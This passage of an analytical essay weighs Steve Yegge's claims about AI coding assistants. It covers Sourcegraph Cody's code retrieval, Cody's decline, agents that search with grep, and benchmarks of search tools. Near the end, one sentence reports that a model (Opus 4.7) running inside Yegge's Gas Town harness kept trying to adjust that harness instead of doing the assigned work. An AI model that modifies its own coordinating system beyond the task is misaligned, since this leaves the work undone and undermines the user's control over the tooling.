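Using an assistant can also mean very different things. In April 2026, Yegge claimed in a post that in most of the industry 20% of engineers were expert users of agents, 60% still used Cursor or a similar chat tool, and 20% refused to use AI. He said the same was true at Google, citing a friend who was a director there. As Willison recorded, Addy Osmani replied for Google that more than 40,000 of its engineers used agents every week, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called the post "completely false". Yegge answered that Google employees from several departments had since backed him up anonymously. He gave no survey to support his claim that 20% of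 engineers refused AI, and that number is hard to reconcile with Dubach's figure.

### Ten times as fast, for four hours a day

By October 2024 Yegge was programming full time again, and his account had become more careful. In *The Death of the Junior Developer, and Other Lessons Learned* (Yegge and Kim, 2024), he described the gains as "spiky". Sometimes he was five or ten times faster, sometimes twice as fast, and sometimes no faster or even slower. His best example was Sourcegraph's head of AI, who had taken a day to build a program for ranking pieces of context that would otherwise have taken him at least a week. Yegge also warned that every answer from an LLM would be partly wrong and so need extra checking, which his 2023 calculation had left out.

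In the same conversation, Yegge said he didn't believe in agents yet, but he raised his estimates a few months later after trying Claude Code. In *Revenge of the junior developer* (2025), he wrote that chat could make a programmer five times as productive as coding by hand, and that agents could be five times as productive as chat. Together, those gains would make a programmer 25 times as productive. Yet in the same post he told finance departments to expect a boost of about five times per developer by the end of 2025, after allowing for learning time. Field evidence from early 2026 doesn't show even a fivefold gain.

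In *The AI Vampire* (February 2026), Yegge warns that working with AI agents is exhausting. He first declares that "10x Productivity is Real" for people who know how to use Claude Code with the latest models, then says he will use the number only "for the sake of argument". He writes that agents do the easy work and leave people with a constant stream of difficult decisions, and that he found himself falling asleep suddenly after long sessions. He also asks who benefits if an engineer becomes ten times as productive. He argues that an engineer who still works eight hours gives the whole gain to the employer and burns out, but if everyone at the company works one hour instead, a competitor puts it out of business.

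Yegge proposes a working day of three to four hours, and admits that he has helped to set unrealistic standards. He has 40 years of experience and nearly unlimited time and tokens, and calls himself "completely unrepresentative of the average developer". Someone who is ten times as productive per hour but can work only four hours instead of eight produces five times as much in a day. At twice the productivity, which is roughly where Yegge says the exhaustion sets in, the shorter day would cancel the whole gain.

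## Is finding the right code the lasting advantage?

Yegge expected Sourcegraph to gain the most of any company selling coding assistants. He thought rivals could match everything about an assistant except its choice of code for the context window, which he called "the only way to affect the quality of the LLM's output".

Yegge's argument draws a commercial conclusion from a technical claim. An LLM may well give better answers when its prompt includes the right code, but it doesn't follow that the company that finds the code will beat its competitors.

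### How much code fits

A million-line code base has about 40 million characters. The largest context window in March 2023 held 100,000 characters, or 0.25% of the code base.

Later models with million-token windows can take in three to four million characters, or 7.5 to 10% of the same code base. A project of 75,000 lines now fits entirely in the window, which removes much of the need to select code from it. But the same window holds at most 0.01% of a billion-line code base, so selection is still necessary there.

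Models also make poor use of the middle of a long input, according to research that one of the hosts mentioned in Latent Space's *The "Normsky" architecture for AI coding agents*, a December 2023 podcast interview with Yegge and Sourcegraph's co-founder Beyang Liu. Liu blamed the training data. Most text refers to something mentioned shortly before, so models are rarely trained to answer questions about a detail buried in a billion lines. Larger windows have therefore weakened Yegge's argument much more for small projects than for the huge ones that Sourcegraph's customers maintain.

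### How Cody chose what to show

Cody handled a request in four steps:

1. The programmer asked for something, such as a test for a particular function.
2. Cody searched the code base for relevant pieces and put them in the context window.
3. It sent those pieces and the request to an LLM, and processed the reply.
4. If the task called for it, Cody inserted the result into the editor.

Programmers call this method retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), because the software retrieves text and adds it to the prompt before the LLM answers. Yegge thought Sourcegraph had the advantage in step two, where rivals could use only the context the editor supplied. In *Cody is Cheating*, he listed three sources of Cody's lasting advantage: embeddings, a code graph and code search.

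An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text. Yegge described lists of 768 numbers and compared them to the answers in a very long game of Twenty Questions. The software computes a list for every piece of the code base in advance. When a programmer asks where the sign-in code is, the software computes a list for the question and fetches the pieces whose lists are most similar. This can find a relevant function that shares no words with the question.

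Keyword search looks for the words themselves. Cody ranked its matches with an adapted form of BM25, a standard scoring formula, according to Sourcegraph's *How Cody understands your codebase*. BM25 gives rare words more weight than common ones, adds less for each repetition of a word, and corrects for the length of the text. At a payments company, "payment" might appear in ten thousand files and "retry" in thirty, so matching "retry" would raise a file's score much more than matching "payment".

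The code graph records where a program defines each function or variable and where other code uses it. Sourcegraph's version is about as precise as a compiler, so it can distinguish two functions with the same name. Sourcegraph's *Why coding agents fail in large codebases* gives an example from the Kubernetes source code. A text search for "allocate" returns 47 unranked matches, whereas the graph returns the definition the programmer wants and the 12 places that call it.

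These searches often find more than will fit in the context window. Yegge called fitting the results in a "bin packing problem". Cody's developers had to decide whether to include a whole function, only its opening lines, or a summary written by another model. They also had to test where in the window to put it, because different LLMs gave more weight to different parts.

### The customer owned the data

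Sourcegraph had no data moat by Yegge's definition, which requires data that others lack. Its customers owned the code and could give both Copilot and Cody access to it. Sourcegraph had built an index of that code, but any competitor with permission to read the code could build another. Salesforce, Yegge's example from another field, is in a stronger position because its customers' sales records are stored in its own system, while code is stored in repositories that other tools can already read.

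Sourcegraph did have a good search tool, which can also be a lasting advantage. Liu compared Cody's lead to Google's over AltaVista, an earlier search engine. Both searched the same public web, and Google won by giving better results. This is a better argument for Sourcegraph than the data moat, but it holds only if the lead stays large enough for customers to notice. In May 2023 Yegge already thought GitHub's code search was "getting admirably close", although he called its code graph an inferior imitation. He also listed openness among the strengths rivals would struggle to reproduce, and boasted that other programming communities were adopting Sourcegraph's graph format. Wider adoption may be good for the format, but it also makes the format a poor barrier to competition.

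### What became of Cody

In May 2023, Yegge promised that Cody would always lead and wrote that it was "easily 10 times better with embeddings turned on", but he gave no measurements. He said that without embeddings, Cody fell back on keyword search, "with unsatisfying results".

Sourcegraph removed the embeddings when Cody Enterprise, the version for large companies, reached general release. It explained that they required sending customers' code to OpenAI, then storing the resulting numbers and keeping them up to date. Its own search engine needed no extra set-up and handled massive code bases. Sourcegraph left open the possibility of bringing embeddings back, and published no comparison of answer quality before and after. Still, it's hard to believe that the company would have given up a tenfold improvement for these reasons.

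The strongest early evidence for Cody came from autocomplete. In the December 2023 interview, Liu said programmers accepted its suggestions about as often as Copilot's, even though Cody used StarCoder, an open model. He credited the context Cody supplied, along with prompt engineering and other work. If he was right, good retrieval had made up for a weaker model. But Cody had only matched Copilot, seven months after Yegge wrote that there was "truly no comparison to Cody".

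In the same interview, Yegge said that Sourcegraph was "not going in the agent direction" and that he would believe in agents when somebody showed him one that worked. Liu criticised a Copilot feature that used an LLM to choose what to search for, read the results and search again. He said it was slow, gave different results each time and found poor context. Cody, he said, ran a few sensible searches and followed the code graph without calling an LLM. He expected agents to need a more formal search procedure at their core, like those in chess programs, with the LLM only suggesting moves.

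Yegge later found an agent that worked, Claude Code, which had no prebuilt index of the user's code. In March 2025, while still employed by Sourcegraph, he wrote that it was clunky but made its competitors feel antiquated, adding "yeah, ours too" in a passage that Willison quoted.

Sourcegraph then changed course. In May 2025 it publicly released Amp, a coding agent that had begun as an internal experiment. A month later, Yap (2025) announced in *Changes to Cody Free, Pro, and Enterprise Starter plans* that the free and Pro versions of Cody would end on July 23, and pointed their users to Amp. He explained that better models could now take on whole tasks with more autonomy, and that Amp was built for this. In December 2025 Amp became a separate company, led by Sourcegraph's founders, Quinn Slack and Liu. Amp said it was already profitable.

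Cody is still sold, but only to enterprise customers, according to DevTools Review's *Cody vs Zed (2026)* (2026), which last checked its plans on December 1, 2026. Real Python's *Sourcegraph Cody* notes that Sourcegraph now gives more prominence to its search products and to a server that supplies code to other companies' agents. Sourcegraph is also replacing Cody's browser chat with its agentic search product, Deep Search, for customers who have that product.

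Sourcegraph decided against agents just before they became useful, so a company with worse search could have beaten Cody with a better agent. Cody's decline therefore doesn't show whether good code search wins customers. Amp's separation from Sourcegraph is harder to reconcile with the idea that search is a lasting advantage. If Amp's customers had been paying mainly for exclusive access to Sourcegraph's search engine, splitting the two into separate companies would have made little sense.

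### Agents that search for themselves

Yegge assumed that a separate search engine had to choose the code before the LLM received the request. A coding agent can do its own searching, often with grep, a free, decades-old command that lists every line containing a given string. The agent searches for a likely name, opens a file, finds a reference to another file, and searches again. If RAG fetches the wrong code, the LLM has to answer from it, but an agent can detect the mistake and try another search.

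Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, has said that early versions of the product used RAG with a local database of embeddings. According to AI Engineer's (2026) notes on a conference talk by Kuba Rogut, Cherny's team found that repeated searching was simpler and worked better. Cline's developers, who build another coding agent, came to a similar conclusion. One of them, quoted in jxnl.co's *why i stopped using rag for coding agents and you should too* (2025), called himself "actively anti-RAG" after years of making his living from RAG.

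Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) gives a practical reason. When thousands of engineers are changing the code, an index falls behind. It can return a function the team renamed two weeks ago, with no warning that the result is out of date. Claude Code instead reads the current files.

But Anthropic says this stops working when someone asks Claude Code to find every instance of a vague pattern in a billion-line code base, because it fills its context window before it starts the work. Anthropic advises companies to write short guides to each part of their code and to start the agent in the relevant directory. It also recommends connecting the agent to a language server, the program that lets an editor jump from a function's name to its definition. Without this connection, a search for a common name returns thousands of matches, and the agent uses up its context window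 opening files to see which ones matter. Anthropic calls the connection one of the most valuable investments for companies that use several programming languages, and says the most sophisticated teams have also given Claude Code a structured search tool.

That is close to what Yegge said in 2023 about the code graph. Anthropic writes that the software and configuration around the model determine Claude Code's performance more than the model alone does. This is notable because Anthropic sells models, although it sells Claude Code too.

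Dan Adler, who took over as Sourcegraph's chief executive when Amp left, also accepted that the method had changed. In *A note from Dan*, Adler (2025) wrote that RAG "rose and fell so fast it became a meme" and that agents that search in a loop were the obvious successors to fetching context once. He argued that these agents still needed a good search engine, because many companies have more code than fits on a laptop and grep can't search code that isn't on the machine.

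### Tests with and without an index

Cursor, which indexes its users' code with embeddings, compared its agent with and without this semantic search in 2025. Rogut (2026), in *RAG is dead, right??*, reports that semantic search improved the accuracy of answers to questions about a code base by 12.5% on average. The effects were smaller in Cursor's trial on live users. AI Engineer explains that many everyday requests don't need the tool, which dilutes the average. Cursor was testing its own product, and Rogut works for turbopuffer, which sells a database for this kind of search. Still, he rightly notes that computing embeddings once saves the cost of the tokens the agent would otherwise use to rediscover the same code in every session.

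By contrast, Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code, told Ars Technica that Anthropic's internal tests had shown no measurable gain from semantic code-navigation tools, according to NeuronFeed's *augment code challenges lean ai coding harness approach with semantic retrieval*. Vinay Perneti, an executive at the rival company Augment Code, replied that the benefit appears in large private code bases, which models haven't seen in training. This fits Augment's own experience with SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from public projects, where its agent did well enough with grep, as jxnl.co's *why grep beat embeddings in our swe bench agent lessons from augment* (2025) recounts. The article also says that grep scales badly to large code bases, and suggests giving agents an embedding search as one tool among several.

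Common benchmarks may also be a poor way to settle this. *ContextBench* (2026), a benchmark for context retrieval, criticizes tests such as SWE-bench for checking only whether the agent's final change works, not how the agent arrived at it. An agent may pass because it searched well or because its model had already learned about the project.

The most detailed figures come from Sourcegraph, which tested agents on more than 40 large public code bases in nine programming languages. In 1,281 scored runs, some agents had only local tools such as grep and others could use Sourcegraph's search. On code bases with fewer than 400,000 lines, access to Sourcegraph lowered the average score by 0.080 on a scale from 0 to 1. On those with 400,000 to two million lines, it raised the average by 0.259. Sourcegraph says its tools also made the agents 38% faster on average and cut the cost of a task from $0.73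 to $0.51.

Two of its examples show where the difference came from. One task was to explain how Kubernetes allocates a certain kind of resource, in a codebase of 1.4 million lines. An agent with local tools explored the code for more than an hour and a half and produced nothing. With Sourcegraph's search, it finished in 89 seconds and scored 0.90. In another task, an agent with local tools correctly changed two of the seven files that needed changing but never found the other five.

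Sourcegraph designed this benchmark and sells the tools that did well on it, so the exact sizes of the gains deserve caution. The loss on smaller code bases is more persuasive, since the company had no reason to invent it. The gains on larger code bases suggest that size alone can make search worthwhile, even though all of the code was public and a model may have seen it in training. The agents made 7,993 keyword searches and 2,449 semantic ones, which makes Yegge's emphasis on embeddings look misplaced, though it doesn't show which kind of search was more useful.

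### The models were not "all about the same"

Yegge's premise that assistants couldn't compete on their LLMs was debatable even in 2023. In *Cody is Cheating*, he supported it by pointing to how fast free models were catching up. A variant of Meta's LLaMA had reached 90% of ChatGPT's performance for $300 of training. Sourcegraph also had some protection if he was wrong, because customers could connect Cody to whichever LLM they preferred.

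By August 2026, Yegge described a large difference between models. He wrote that Anthropic's Opus "could not (and still cannot) understand" his game Wyvern, while Claude Fable 5, from the tier above Opus, had worked through more than half of what he called a 100-year backlog. Both models had access to his code and his methods of supplying context. This is one programmer's judgment of one old and peculiar code base, but it contradicts the premise of his 2023 argument.

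Sourcegraph found the opposite pattern in a small test. On nine tasks that required a lot of searching, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, scored 0.698 with Sourcegraph's search and no code on the local disk. Fable 5, with all the code on disk but without Sourcegraph's tools, scored 0.568 and cost almost twice as much per point of quality. Sonnet scored higher on six of the nine tasks. However, the tasks favoured search, and the test didn't include Fable 5 with Sourcegraph's tools, the combination a customer with a large code base would probably want. The result is compatible with Yegge's experience, because a weaker model with good search can beat a stronger one when the code is hard to find and still lose to it when the code is hard to understand.

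Differences between models also create a commercial problem that Yegge didn't discuss in 2023. The companies that make the best models now sell their own coding agents. Sourcegraph could connect Cody to a competitor's model, but then had to pay that competitor for the part of the product that was improving fastest.

### Who gets paid for context

Sourcegraph has kept its business in search across very large code bases, where its tests show the largest benefit. It now offers that search to agents from any company, including Claude Code and Cursor. Adler describes customers with a million repositories, for whom a good index may be very valuable. This is a narrower ambition than Yegge's "goliath", and it depends on other companies' agents remaining popular and on their makers not building an equally good index.

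Yegge has since lost faith in selling the layer around the model. Gas Town, a program he built to coordinate many coding agents, worked "brilliantly" with Opus 4.6 but failed with Opus 4.7, which kept trying to adjust Gas Town instead of doing other work. Yegge replaced it with a private system for his own use. He now believes that every project will need its own system and that the people selling reusable ones will all soon be broke.
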